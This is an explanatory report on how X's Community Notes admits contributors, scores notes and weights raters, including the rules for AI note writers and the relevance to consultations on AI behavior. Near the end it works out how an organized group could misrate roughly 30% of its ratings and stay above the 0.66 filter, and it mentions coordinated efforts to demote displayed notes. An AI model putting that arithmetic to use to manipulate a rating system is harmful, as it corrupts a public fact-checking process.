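# Contributor rules and volunteer raters in Community Notes, compared with random sampling for consultations on AI behavior

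## How Community Notes works and why it matters who rates

Community Notes is a fact-checking program on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. X displays a note beneath the post only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Twitter began the program in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and renamed it in November 2022. It has grown a great deal since then. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a copy of its scoring model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters. Facebook, Instagram and Threads now have a version too. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note there also appears only if people who disagreed in past ratings agree on it.

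These raters volunteer rather than being appointed or drawn by lot, and those whose ratings tend to match the final outcomes gain influence. The program is therefore a large working example of one way to decide whose opinions count, and people have begun to propose its scoring method for governance problems well outside fact-checking.

### From proposal to display

A contributor is a person whom X has admitted to Community Notes. Every contributor may rate notes, and some may also write them. For example, if a post presents a photograph of a flooded street as yesterday's news, a contributor who recognizes it from a storm ten years ago might write a sentence or two and link to the newspaper that first printed it. Ordinary users can also request a note, and if enough of them do, X alerts contributors with a strong writing record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to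 Community Notes, from Twitter to X*).

At this stage only other contributors can see the note. Any of them may rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The scoring software converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, recalculates its scores about every hour, and assigns each note a status. Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, which is also the status of notes that fall between Helpful and Not Helpful. A Helpful note appears publicly under the post, and a Not Helpful note is one that raters have rejected.

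According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X waits between 30 and 60 minutes before showing a note that passes the test. The note's status can then change until two weeks after its creation, when X locks it. Raters can therefore get a displayed note taken down, and some have organized to do so. Columbia Journalism Review found users on Telegram working to push displayed notes back to "Needs More Ratings" status.

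By Laprevotte's count, X published 10.7% of the notes that contributors proposed between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256).

X has let AI systems propose notes since July 2025, and eight AI bots now write half of them, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees, and *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a fixed principle. As AI writes more of the notes, most of the remaining human influence comes from rating them.

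### The scoring model

The software does not simply count votes. It tries to predict every rating from a few numbers about the rater and the note. In the notation of Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, the predicted rating r that one person gives one note is

r = μ + h + i + f·g

- μ is the general mood, meaning how readily raters as a whole answer Helpful.
- h is the rater's own generosity. Some people mark nearly everything Helpful and others almost nothing.
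- i is the note intercept, the part of a note's support that the raters' viewpoints and generosity do not explain.
- f is the rater factor, which places a person on the main line of disagreement among raters, and g places the note on the same line. Their product is positive when rater and note lie on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

The software estimates all these numbers together from the ratings, without labels for who is conservative or progressive. Two people end up close to each other on the line if they have rated the same notes similarly.

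The intercept i determines a note's status. The original version, which Twitter's researchers described in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), labels a note Helpful when i is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful when i is at most −0.08. Later versions have moved the lower cut-off slightly, but 0.40 remains the core standard for display. This requirement is steep because ratings run from 0 to 1, and a note has to score 0.40 higher than the mood, the raters' generosity and the match of viewpoints would predict. The exact figure is a design choice. Wojcik and colleagues wanted few false positives, even if that meant missing good notes, because publicly displaying a bad note could harm the community and the company's reputation.

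### Two raters and two notes

Take two contributors, Ana and Ben, who sit at opposite ends of the line, with rater factors of +1 and −1. Let the general mood be 0.5 and let neither of them be unusually generous, so that h is zero for both. The first note is the one about the old flood photograph, and both rate it Helpful. The second accuses a politician of lying about a tax plan. Ana finds it Helpful and Ben finds it Not Helpful. Leaving the penalties in the fitting procedure aside for a moment, these values reproduce the four ratings exactly:

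| Note | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Viewpoint match (f·g) | Note intercept (i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 for both | 0.5 |
| Tax plan | 1 | 0 | +0.5 for Ana, −0.5 for Ben | 0 |

If eight more people with Ana's viewpoint join and rate as she does, the photograph note has ten Helpful ratings out of ten and the tax note has nine out of ten. A majority vote would display both notes, and so would the rule Twitter used early in the pilot, which required 84% of ratings to be Helpful. Under the scoring model, the tax note's intercept stays at zero because the difference in viewpoint accounts for all of its support, so the note stays hidden. Ranking items by support from people who usually disagree, instead of by total votes, is called bridging.

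If Ben has not rated the tax note yet, its nine Helpful ratings from Ana's side could mean that everyone would like the note or that only her side would. The fitting procedure favors the second explanation. It minimizes squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. Of the 0.5 by which the ratings exceed the general mood, about 0.42 goes to the viewpoint match and 0.08 to the intercept, so Helpful ratings from one side alone do little for a note, however many there are.

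The same penalty makes 0.40 a test of quantity as well as of breadth. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With k real ratings that exceed expectation by some average amount,

i = average excess × k / (k + 8.97)

The photograph note, with its average excess of 0.5, would reach only 0.26 after ten ratings and would need 36 ratings of the same quality to pass. Many real notes are also held back by too few ratings. Among 529,847 notes with the status Needs More Ratings that cleared every other test in the core model, Laprevotte found that 33.7% had an average high enough to pass if similar ratings had kept coming.

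The equation is best read as the center of a larger system. A note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and its Helpful ratings must outnumber its Not Helpful ones by a minimum margin. X has added other scoring models, one of which allows notes with fewer ratings to be published. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core model, only 59.2% of the notes X had published met both the intercept and factor conditions, though the reconstruction matches X's scores only moderately well.

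Wojcik and colleagues used survey experiments on Twitter users to test whether bridging picks better notes than voting does. In December 2021, people who saw a note that the bridging model chose were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. For notes that the 84% rule chose, the reduction was 22%. Democrats rated the model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten points more. The researchers also used that survey to pick the winning algorithm from several candidates, so the results probably overstate its performance. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, and 64% of respondents found the chosen notes helpful. That is still a solid result for notes that volunteers wrote, though it comes from the company that built the system.

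The model can bridge only the divisions that appear among its raters, so its results depend on who is in the pool. Ben's ratings alone revealed that the tax note divided people. If nobody with his viewpoint had joined, the ratings would not have shown the disagreement, and the tax note would have looked exactly like the photograph note.

### Three decisions about people

X makes three separate decisions about the people in Community Notes, and it is easy to run them together.

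Community Notes has rules for who may join, who may write notes, and whose ratings count. People apply to join, and X periodically reviews the applications against conditions such as account age and a verified phone number. As Twitter announced in 2022, new contributors start by rating notes and may write their own once their Rating Impact, a score for early ratings that matched a note's later status, reaches five. Community Notes' documentation page *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a rater helpfulness score, which also measures past agreement with final statuses and determines whether a person's ratings enter a later round of scoring.

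The decisions can have different results for the same person. A contributor may help decide hundreds of notes without ever writing one, or rate notes every evening for a year and still have no say in that later round. People enter by volunteering, but their influence after that depends heavily on their record of agreeing with outcomes that the raters themselves produce.

### Volunteers, lots and quotas

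To find out what users in general thought of the notes, Twitter's researchers (Wojcik and colleagues) drew a random sample of Twitter users, with separate draws by age, gender and level of activity, and excluded anyone already in the program. They already had many ratings from volunteers, but they could not learn from people who chose to take part how everyone else would react.

Suppose a public library with 10,000 cardholders wants to know whether they would like it to open on Sundays. The cardholders are the target population, meaning all the people whose views the process claims to reflect. If the library leaves a form on the front desk, the people who fill it in are a self-selected pool, because they chose to take part and no one else had a known chance of being included. Frequent visitors will see the form, but people who stay away because they work every weekday may never learn of it,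 even though Sunday opening matters most to them.

The library could instead draw a probability sample by picking 200 card numbers at random and writing to their owners. Every cardholder then has a 2% chance of being invited, and because this probability is known, the library can calculate how far random variation might have skewed the result. The draw only determines who is invited, and some of those people won't reply.

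The library could more cheaply recruit people at the entrance, or through a firm with a paid online panel, until the group has the same proportions of men and women and of young and old as the membership. This quota sample resembles the membership in the traits the library chose to match. It may still be as unrepresentative as the pile of forms on the desk in other respects, such as how often people visit or how strongly they feel about Sundays.

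The library wants to estimate what its members think. Community Notes is designed to find notes that people of different viewpoints will accept, and it can do that without measuring how many people hold each viewpoint. A method that works for one purpose may fail for the other, so Community Notes' success at choosing notes is not enough reason to use its contributor rules for a public consultation.

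A company that trains a chatbot, or a public body that oversees one, may want the public's view on how the chatbot should behave. For example, it may ask whether the chatbot should give an opinion on abortion when a user asks, or how far it should go along with a request that could hurt the user. The target population might be every adult in a country, including people who have never used a chatbot. The organizer has to decide whether to let people volunteer and give more influence to those who build up a good record, or to invite people at random and count each of them equally.

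## Joining Community Notes and earning the right to write

X already selects new Community Notes contributors at random, but only from people who have applied. Those it admits must then earn the right to write notes.

### Who can apply

Applicants need a verified phone number and an X account that is in good standing and at least six months old. X gave these conditions in testimony to Canadian members of Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, and said it had 800,000 contributors worldwide, more than 30,000 of them Canadian.

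The conditions have changed little since the pilot. *Signing up*, an undated page of Twitter's guide from when the program was called Birdwatch, required the same account age and no recent notice of a rule violation. It was stricter about the phone number, which had to come from a trusted American carrier and could not belong to any other Birdwatch account. Twitter wanted to make it more likely that contributors were real people and not bots or hostile actors. Under such rules, someone who wants to run many accounts needs a different phone number for each and has to wait until the accounts are six months old.

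These conditions exclude anyone who joined X in the past six months, has recently broken its rules, or doesn't want to give the company a phone number. None of the conditions concerns what people know or believe.

### A lottery among applicants

X told Canadian members of Parliament that it brings in applicants every week through a "fair and randomized process". Unlike a random sample of X's users, this draw includes only people who chose to apply, so it does not make the contributors representative of those users.

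In the library example, suppose that 300 of the 10,000 cardholders fill in the form at the front desk, and the library draws 60 of the forms from a hat because its meeting has room for only 60 people. Everyone who filled in a form has a 20% chance of a seat, and the other 9,700 cardholders have none. If retired people make up 30% of the cardholders but 80% of those who filled in the form, about 48 of the 60 seats will go to retired people, because a draw that is fair to the applicants still reproduces any imbalance in who applied.

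For any one user of X,

chance of becoming a contributor = chance of being eligible × chance of applying if eligible × chance of admission after applying

A lottery can make the last of these equal for everyone. People's chance of applying still depends on whether they have heard of the program, how much time they have and how strongly they feel about misleading posts. X does not set that chance and has no record of it, so it cannot draw conclusions about its users from its contributors the way a pollster can draw conclusions about a population from a probability sample. The makeup of the pool therefore depends mostly on who volunteers.

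The lottery may matter even less than this suggests. In the pilot, Twitter promised to admit everyone who met the conditions and to draw lots only when it had more applicants than places. If a company eventually admits everyone on its waiting list, the draw affects when people join but not who ends up in the pool. It still helps security, because a group that applies on the same day cannot count on being admitted together.

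When places in the pilot were short, Twitter also weighted the draw toward applicants who had recently been active on the platform, because they were more likely to take part, and toward those who tended to follow and engage with different tweets than existing contributors did. Twitter said the second preference was meant to make it less likely that most contributors would share one ideology, background or set of interests. It selected for this diversity using people's behavior on the platform rather than their answers to questions about their politics.

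The two preferences could conflict, because the first brings in more heavy users, who may resemble each other in ways unrelated to ideology, while the second brings in people whose interests the pool lacks. Neither could reach a group that had not applied. In its description to the Canadian members of Parliament, X mentions only randomness, so the pilot's preference for unusual applicants is best treated as a past rule unless X confirms that it still applies.

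### How ratings earn points

Newcomers start with a Rating Impact of zero and must reach five before they can write notes. Social Media Today quoted this rule from the company's guide in December 2022, and Alimohammadi and colleagues still described a minimum Rating Impact for new writers in 2026.

The score depends on three things: what the contributor answered, when they answered, and what status the note later received.

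- If the contributor rated the note before it had a status, and the rating agrees with the status it goes on to receive, the score rises. This works for both verdicts, so correctly picking out a bad note counts as well as picking out a good one.
- If the contributor rated the note before it had a status and the verdict goes the other way, the score falls.
- If the note never gets beyond Needs More Ratings, the score stays where it was.
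- If the note already had a status when the contributor rated it, the rating earns nothing.

Without the timing rule, a newcomer could mark five notes already on display as Helpful and start writing a minute later. Community Notes' documentation says that a similar restriction in the rater helpfulness score is meant to stop people from raising their scores by rating old notes with clear labels, and that it also rewards quick rating.

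The program is short of quick ratings. Miller and colleagues report that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and at least five to become Not Helpful. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with the status Needs More Ratings had received fewer than ten. Newcomers who want to write have to spend time rating these undecided notes, so the rule supplies the program with labor as well as testing them.

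Earning the right to write can take a fair amount of work, because most notes never reach a verdict. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, Miller and colleagues found that 10.4% became Helpful and 9.0% became Not Helpful. If a rating that matches the verdict adds one point and a mismatch removes one, a newcomer who rates such notes early and is always right would need about 26 ratings to earn five points, since only about one in five would count. Someone who is right four times out of five would need about 43. Notes with very few ratings reach verdicts less often, so a newcomer who rates many of those would need more ratings.

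Five points is not strong evidence of good judgment. With the same one-point steps, about a third of people who rated by tossing a coin would reach five within their first 25 ratings that counted, and nearly all would get there eventually if they kept going. If the score can fall below zero, only about 13% of people who read carefully but agree with the verdict 40% of the time would ever reach five, however long they kept rating. The threshold is therefore better at holding back people who persistently disagree with the outcome than people who rate at random. Researchers have used the program's own data to test whether the threshold also leads people to rate dishonestly.

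### Writing Impact and the lock

Once contributors start writing notes, they have a second score, Writing Impact, which rises when one of their notes becomes Helpful and falls when one becomes Not Helpful. Notes that stay at Needs More Ratings don't affect it.

Most people who write notes will struggle to build a large score. At the rates Miller and colleagues report, 100 notes by human writers would receive about ten Helpful verdicts and nine Not Helpful ones. If each verdict moves the score by one point, the net gain would be between one and two points.

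X also has a higher rank, called top writer, which requires at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones. The difference must also be at least 4% of all the notes the person has written. 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 met this standard. X gives top writers' notes priority when it notifies contributors about notes to rate, and lets top writers see which posts users have requested notes on. Because a note cannot become Helpful until enough people have rated it, this priority makes it easier for top writers to improve their records.

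Writers can also lose the right to write, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, when at least three of their five most recent notes have become Not Helpful. Older notes don't count, so a writer with a Writing Impact of 50 would be locked out if two of their next five notes became Helpful and three became Not Helpful, even though their score would still be 49.

Twitter described the lock as temporary when it introduced the rule in 2022. Locked writers can't write notes but can still rate them, so they can rebuild a record the same way newcomers build one.

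The table below follows an imaginary newcomer, Dana, through these rules. We again assume that every match or Helpful note adds one point and every mismatch or Not Helpful note removes one. We also assume that regaining the right to write takes five more points of Rating Impact, the same as earning it did.

| What happens | Rating Impact | Writing Impact | May Dana write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana joins | 0 | 0 | No |
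| Dana rates 20 undecided notes: 16 stay undecided, 3 verdicts match and 1 does not | 2 | 0 | No |
| Dana rates 10 notes that are already on display | 2 | 0 | No |
| Dana rates 15 more undecided notes: 12 stay undecided and 3 verdicts match | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Dana's first note becomes Helpful | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| The second becomes Not Helpful | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| The third becomes Helpful | 5 | 1 | Yes |
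| The fourth becomes Not Helpful | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| The fifth becomes Not Helpful | 5 | −1 | No, locked |
| Dana goes back to rating and gains 5 points | 10 | −1 | Yes |

Dana gave 35 early ratings to earn the right to write and lost it after five notes. The first test did not involve any writing, and someone who recognizes good notes may still choose weak sources or add opinions when writing their own. The lock is the first rule that depends on how well a contributor writes, and by then other contributors have already spent time rating the bad notes.

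### From newcomers to everyone

Twitter introduced the requirement in September 2022. At first it applied only to new contributors, while existing ones could keep writing notes without first earning the right to do so. Twitter also planned to admit larger groups of applicants more often, and said it would watch whether this affected the quality or frequency of contributions.

In December 2022, the company extended the requirement to everyone. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the terms for people who had joined before September. They kept the right to write if they had a Rating Impact of at least five or a Writing Impact of at least one. The second option let people who had shown they could write a helpful note keep writing, even if they had rated little. Those who met neither condition had to earn five points, as newcomers did.

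Twitter said that average note quality had risen under the September rule, but BGR's account of the change gives no figures to support this. The survey results Twitter published with the September announcement cannot support it either, because they came from notes written before the rule took effect.

The claim is plausible, because stopping the least successful writers from writing should raise the average even if nobody improves. But a rise between September and December 2022 could have other causes. The pool was growing, more people in the United States were starting to see notes, and the company changed owners in October. To isolate the rule's effect, X would have needed to compare newcomers who had to earn the right to write with similar newcomers who did not, for example by applying the rule to half of them at random.

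If by quality the company meant the share of notes that raters found helpful, the rule could raise that share simply by choosing writers whose tastes match the raters'. Confirming that accuracy improved would require a check by someone outside the program.

### Entry rules at Meta and TikTok

Meta's entry conditions closely resemble X's. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account that is more than six months old and in good standing. The account must also have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An account is in good standing if it has not broken the rules against the most serious harms, such as terrorism and fraud, or repeatedly broken the others. Businesses may also join.

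Meta has also used a lottery. According to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a document for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, the company admitted eligible people gradually and at random from a waitlist. This has the same limitation as X's draw, since people first had to join the waitlist.

The two systems differ after admission. Under the rules Meta updated on September 9, 2026, contributors can write notes as well as rate them, and Meta describes no score they must earn first. A person's ratings start to count only after they have submitted ten, but those ten don't have to agree with other people's ratings or match the outcome.

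Meta has fully launched Community Notes only in the United States. People in 16 Latin American countries, from Mexico to Argentina, can sign up to test it, but Meta does not yet publish notes there.

Meta's early results were modest. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported in 2025 that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, about one for every five contributors, and that Meta had published 6% of them, or roughly 900. Laprevotte found a higher share, 10.7%, on X for a later period. The gap should not be attributed to X's writing requirement, because Meta's program was only a few months old and a note can fail as easily from too few ratings as from poor quality.

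The same Engadget report describes a test in which anyone who saw a published note could rate it with a thumbs up or down. This does not get around self-selection, because under the 2026 rules only contributors decide whether a note appears. Meta treats likes and dislikes from ordinary users as feedback.

*Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the participation rules of X, Meta, TikTok (whose version is called Footnotes) and YouTube, using the companies' own documents from July 2025. All four limited who was eligible and then decided which eligible people to admit. Only X's documents described a standard of past performance that people had to meet before writing notes. YouTube gave its users the least influence. They could write notes, but outside raters paid by YouTube decided whether those notes were helpful.

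The researchers also tried to join all four programs, but TikTok and YouTube did not let them in. A person who meets the published conditions may apply, but the company still decides who gets in.

### How AI writers get in

According to Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*, AI writers had to start in a test mode and pass an automated evaluation before their notes could go live. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025.

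An AI writer cannot earn Rating Impact, because only people rate notes. Its developer registers an X account that does not already belong to a contributor, with a verified email address and phone number. The system then writes practice notes, and X's software checks the 50 most recent ones. Miller and colleagues describe three tests:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- At least 98% must get past a program that detects harassment and abuse.
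- The notes must score well enough on a small language model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful, judging by whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% must score above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

X trained that language model on people's past ratings and the resulting verdicts, so AI writers need a favorable prediction based on those verdicts. Human newcomers instead have to agree with verdicts that other raters are about to reach.

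Few systems fail these tests once they have written enough notes. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the 52 that did, five failed, all on the predicted-helpfulness test. Another 15 passed but never published a note for people to rate, and the remaining 32 published at least one.

The stricter control comes afterward, as a daily quota. X calculates a hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by the number of all notes that count. A new AI writer may submit ten notes a day. Later, a hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500, though the quota can only grow gradually. If three of the last five notes with a verdict are Not Helpful, the limit falls to five a day, and if eight of the last ten are, it falls to two. The first condition is close to the one that locks a human writer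 out completely, but an AI writer who meets it can still submit five notes a day.

Indicator found that eight AI writers produced half of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, by Miller and colleagues' count, X's own system, which operates through several accounts, wrote 52% of the notes that became Helpful. X subjects its system to the same tests and quotas as other operators' systems, but these apply to each account and do not cap the share of notes that one operator may write.

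## How a rating record decides whose ratings count

A contributor can earn the right to write notes through Rating Impact and still have no say in the final scoring of other people's notes, because a different measure, the rater helpfulness score, determines whether their ratings enter the later scoring round.

Contributors with poor scores can keep rating, but they lose influence because the software leaves out their ratings when it fits the main model for the last time. This is easy to confuse with losing the ability to rate. Alimohammadi and colleagues, for example, write in one passage that the scores X introduced in September 2022 govern people's ability to keep rating as well as writing.

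A contributor can meet the requirement for one score but not the other because Rating Impact is a total and the rater helpfulness score is a share. Suppose someone's early ratings matched 30 verdicts and missed 25. Each match adds a point and each miss subtracts one, so that person has a Rating Impact of five and may write notes, but their match rate of 55% is too low for their ratings to count. After her first 20 ratings, Dana, the imaginary newcomer, had three matches and one miss. Her match rate of 75% was high enough for her ratings to count, but she was three points short of being allowed to write notes.

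### The formula and the cut-offs

Community Notes' documentation gives the formula as

rater helpfulness score = (s − 10h) / t

- t is the number of valid ratings the person has made.
- s is the number of those valid ratings that matched the note's final status.
- h is the number of notes the person rated Helpful even though other raters overwhelmingly considered them harassment or abuse. Each one cancels ten matches, and it counts whether or not the rating was valid.

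A rating is valid only if the rater gave it before they could have known the verdict. The note must eventually receive a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful, and the rating must come before the first verdict. If the verdict later flips from one to the other, the deadline moves to the most recent flip. The rating must also come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes all the rating data after that and anyone could look up how others rated. For notes written before May 18, 2022, only the first five ratings are valid.

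Ratings that miss these deadlines still affect the note as much as any others. They just don't affect the rater's score.

A person's ratings enter the later round only if that person

- has made at least 10 ratings, on notes that have at least five ratings each
- has made at least one valid rating
- has a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66
- passes two tests on the notes they have written, if any of those notes has received at least five ratings.

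This documentation dates from 2024. Community Notes' scoring code from August 2025 has the same default cut-offs but calculates the harassment penalty differently. The penalty is 10 matches for a note with a harassment score of 2 and grows in proportion to the score, so each supporter of a note that scores 3 loses 15 matches.

### Three rating records

| Record | Calculation | Score | Do the ratings count? |
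|---|---|---|---|
| 22 matches in 30 valid ratings | 22/30 | 0.73 | Yes |
| The same, plus one Helpful rating on a note judged to be severe harassment | (22 − 10)/30 | 0.40 | No |
| 9 matches on 10 uncontested notes and 4 on 10 contested ones | 13/20 | 0.65 | No |

These examples assume that the person has not written any notes, and they use the flat penalty of ten.

The harassment penalty is severe for anyone with a short record. To get from 0.40 back to 0.66, the second person would need 23 more valid ratings, all of them matches. If they kept matching 73% of verdicts, they would need about 107. Getting that many valid ratings could take more than 500 early ratings, since only about one in five of the notes that Miller and colleagues counted reached a verdict. Someone with 800 matches in 1,000 valid ratings would only drop from 0.80 to 0.79.

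The third person misses the cut-off by one rating. They judge uncontested notes very well but match the eventual verdict on only 40% of contested ones. If they rated ten more uncontested notes with the same accuracy, they would have 22 matches in 30 and would pass. At these match rates, they need at least 52% of their valid ratings to be on uncontested notes to pass. Because the formula does not adjust for how difficult or divisive a note is, this person can gain influence by choosing easier notes, without judging any better.

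Most notes never reach a verdict, and those notes do not affect a rater's score. Bridging tends to leave the most divisive notes at Needs More Ratings. A partisan who marks every note from their own side Helpful is therefore not penalized when such notes stay hidden, and may look quite reliable because of a few uncontroversial notes about old photographs. Someone who rates only notes that never get a verdict has no valid ratings, so the later round excludes their ratings however careful they are.

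The minimum of one valid rating is very low. A person with ten ratings, only one of them valid, has a perfect score of 1 if that one matches. If people rated by tossing a coin, half would pass after their first valid rating, but only about 6% would pass after 20. Unlike the Rating Impact threshold, the filter gets better at catching careless raters as their records grow.

### Losing influence by writing bad notes

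Contributors who write notes can lose their influence as raters even if they rate perfectly. The first of the two tests for writers is

share of notes that became Helpful − 5 × share that became Not Helpful ≥ 0

The Helpful and Not Helpful shares are both calculated from all the writer's notes with at least five ratings, so a writer needs five Helpful notes to make up for each Not Helpful one. The other test requires an average note intercept of at least 0.05.

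Dana wrote five notes, of which two became Helpful and three became Not Helpful. If all five had enough ratings, her result on the first test is 0.4 − 5 × 0.6 = −2.6, which is below zero. She later earned back the right to write by rating other people's notes, but that does not change this result. To offset her three Not Helpful notes she needs 15 Helpful ones, so she would have to write 13 more, with no further Not Helpful notes, before her own ratings counted again. Deleting the bad notes would not help, because X still counts notes deleted after May 19, 2022.

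An ordinary writer could easily fail this test. If each note independently had the success and failure rates that Miller and colleagues found for human-written notes, someone who had written ten would have about a 39% chance of passing, nearly always because none were rated Not Helpful. The true figure could be quite different, because writers differ in skill and many of their notes get less attention than the ones Miller and colleagues counted. According to Community Notes' documentation, the test removes only a small percentage of raters, which is possible because people who have never written a note are exempt.

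Someone who judges other people's notes well may still write poor ones, so the rule probably removes some useful raters. It also makes it harder for a group to write misleading notes and rate them highly, because each rejected note can stop its author's ratings from counting.

### Two rounds of scoring

The documentation describes two rounds of scoring with the filter between them. In the code, the main steps are as follows:

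1. The software sets aside people with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. It fits the scoring model to everyone else's ratings and gives the notes provisional verdicts.
2. It compares each person's valid ratings with these verdicts, applies the tests for writers, and drops the ratings of everyone who fails.
3. From the remaining ratings, it works out which notes people of different viewpoints have marked as spam, harassment or abuse. It then recalculates the helpfulness scores with the harassment penalty and applies the filter again.
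4. It fits the scoring model once more, using only the ratings of people who passed. This fit supplies the note intercepts that the model compares with the 0.40 standard for display.

X's *Note ranking code* describes a prescoring program, which assesses the raters, and a final scoring program, which uses those assessments to score the notes. X runs each as often as possible on the latest data, and anyone reproducing its results has to give the prescoring program data an hour older than the final program's. The final program keeps the raters' generosity and viewpoints fixed at their prescoring values and changes only the numbers for the notes.

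People who fail the filter still have some influence on the first round, because their ratings help produce the provisional verdicts that the software uses to decide who passes. Suppose many careless raters support a bad note and their ratings give it a favorable provisional verdict. Careful raters who rejected the note then have a miss on their records, even if it fails in the second round after the filter removes the careless raters.

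Alimohammadi and colleagues call this kind of design consensus-based auditing, because it judges raters by how often they agree with an outcome that the raters themselves produce. No fact-checker or other outside authority confirms that the verdicts were right. Whether the design also leads people to hide their real opinions depends on how contributors respond to it.

X also runs topic models, which apply the same equation to notes on a single subject but don't use the filter. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) explains that these models perform best without the filter, because it removes too many ratings for them to make confident predictions. A person whose record excludes them from the core model's later round can therefore still influence a note's score in a topic model.

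### Extra weight for spotting inaccurate notes

Community Notes' software uses helpfulness scores only as a yes-or-no filter when it calculates the note intercept, although the documentation describes them as a way to give "more weight" to good contributors. The final fit excludes ratings from a person with a score of 0.65 and treats ratings from people with scores of 0.67 and 0.99 the same.

X does use a graded weight elsewhere. Contributors who find fault with a note can select reasons from a list, and the software fits a separate model to three of them: incorrect information, missing or unreliable sources, and sources that do not support the note. This model gives each note a score for inaccuracy and poor sourcing, and each rater a reputation for identifying such notes. Complaints from raters with a high reputation raise a note's score more. A note that scores above 0.263 cannot become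 Helpful through the main model, even if its intercept is high enough.

Only people who pass the helpfulness filter take part in this model, so past ratings affect their influence twice. The extra weight gives a rater with a good reputation more power to stop a bad note, but no more power to get a good one displayed. Reputation again comes from patterns in the ratings, and nobody checks the sources independently.

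### Would graded weights work better?

A graded weight could replace the sharp cut-off in the main model too. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose adding one number for each rater, which turns the scoring equation into

r = μ + h + ρ·i + f·g

Here ρ measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes once the model has accounted for that person's generosity and viewpoint. If ρ is 1 for everybody, this is the ordinary equation. If a rater's ρ is close to zero, their ratings barely affect the note intercept, and a higher ρ gives them more influence. The software would learn ρ from the ratings along with the other parameters, so someone just below today's cut-off would keep some influence.

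Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They split the data in half and found that ρ was a stable trait of each rater. On notes with many ratings, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the ordinary equation to reach the same accuracy.

The researchers had no list of objectively good notes to compare with, so they judged the accuracy of the real-world results by how well the ratings predicted one another and how quickly the estimates settled. The method can reach the raters' collective judgment sooner, but these results cannot establish whether that judgment is correct. The researchers also compared the method with the basic equation, not X's full production system, so the results are better evidence that graded weights improve on equal influence than that they improve on X's particular filter.

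Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight people by how consistently they rate. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the person's usual generosity and how well the person's viewpoint matches the note's. It then measures how much the prediction errors vary for each person and gives more weight to people whose errors vary less. If one rater's errors have half the variance of another's, that rater counts twice as much. People can disagree with most verdicts and keep their influence if they do so consistently. The researchers report that this method predicted new ratings better than X's algorithm did.

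Goyal and colleagues object to rewarding consistency because committed partisans are very consistent. Someone who marks every note from one side Helpful and every note from the other Not Helpful is easy to predict, but their ratings contain no information about which notes are good. This is a serious objection, and better predictions of ratings do not answer it, because a model can predict partisans' ratings well without providing any information about the notes. But ρ still rewards agreement with the other raters' estimate of quality, so it would give less weight to a person who is right when most others are wrong.

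### Quality and resistance to manipulation

X says it uses helpfulness scores to improve the scoring of notes and to make the system harder to manipulate. In its documentation, X calls them "a simple first approach" to both goals.

The case that the filter improves quality rests mainly on the finding that raters differ in lasting ways. If some people's ratings carry more information than others', past ratings can help identify those people, and the split-half results from Goyal and colleagues support this. Those results do not show that 0.66 is a good threshold or that a match rate is the best measure. The survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues don't settle this either, because they compared the bridging model with a voting rule and did not isolate the filter's effect. A direct test would score the same notes with and without the filter and ask a random sample of users, or a panel of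 fact-checkers, which set of displayed notes was better.

Every rating the filter removes also leaves less evidence about a note. The flood photograph note needed 36 ratings of the same quality to reach an intercept of 0.40. If a quarter of its raters failed the filter, 48 people would have to rate it before 36 ratings counted. X's experience with its topic models confirms that this loss can outweigh the benefit of filtering where ratings are scarce.

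Manipulation is a particular concern because the rules are public. X releases the scoring code whenever it updates the scorer, and publishes the notes, ratings and contributor data daily. This lets outsiders check the system, but also lets an organized group find out exactly what record its members need for their ratings to count.

The filter does stop some simple attacks. New accounts cannot affect the core model until they have ten ratings and a valid match. This barrier is useful because the model places people with few ratings near the middle of the line of disagreement. Goyal and colleagues point out that new raters therefore look like neutral judges, whose ratings have the most effect on a note's estimated quality. People who rate at random or consistently support rejected notes also tend to lose their influence over time.

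A patient group can get around the 0.66 cutoff. If its members match 95% of verdicts when they rate honestly, they could use about 30% of their valid ratings to support bad notes or attack good ones, get every one of those wrong, and still score just above the cutoff.

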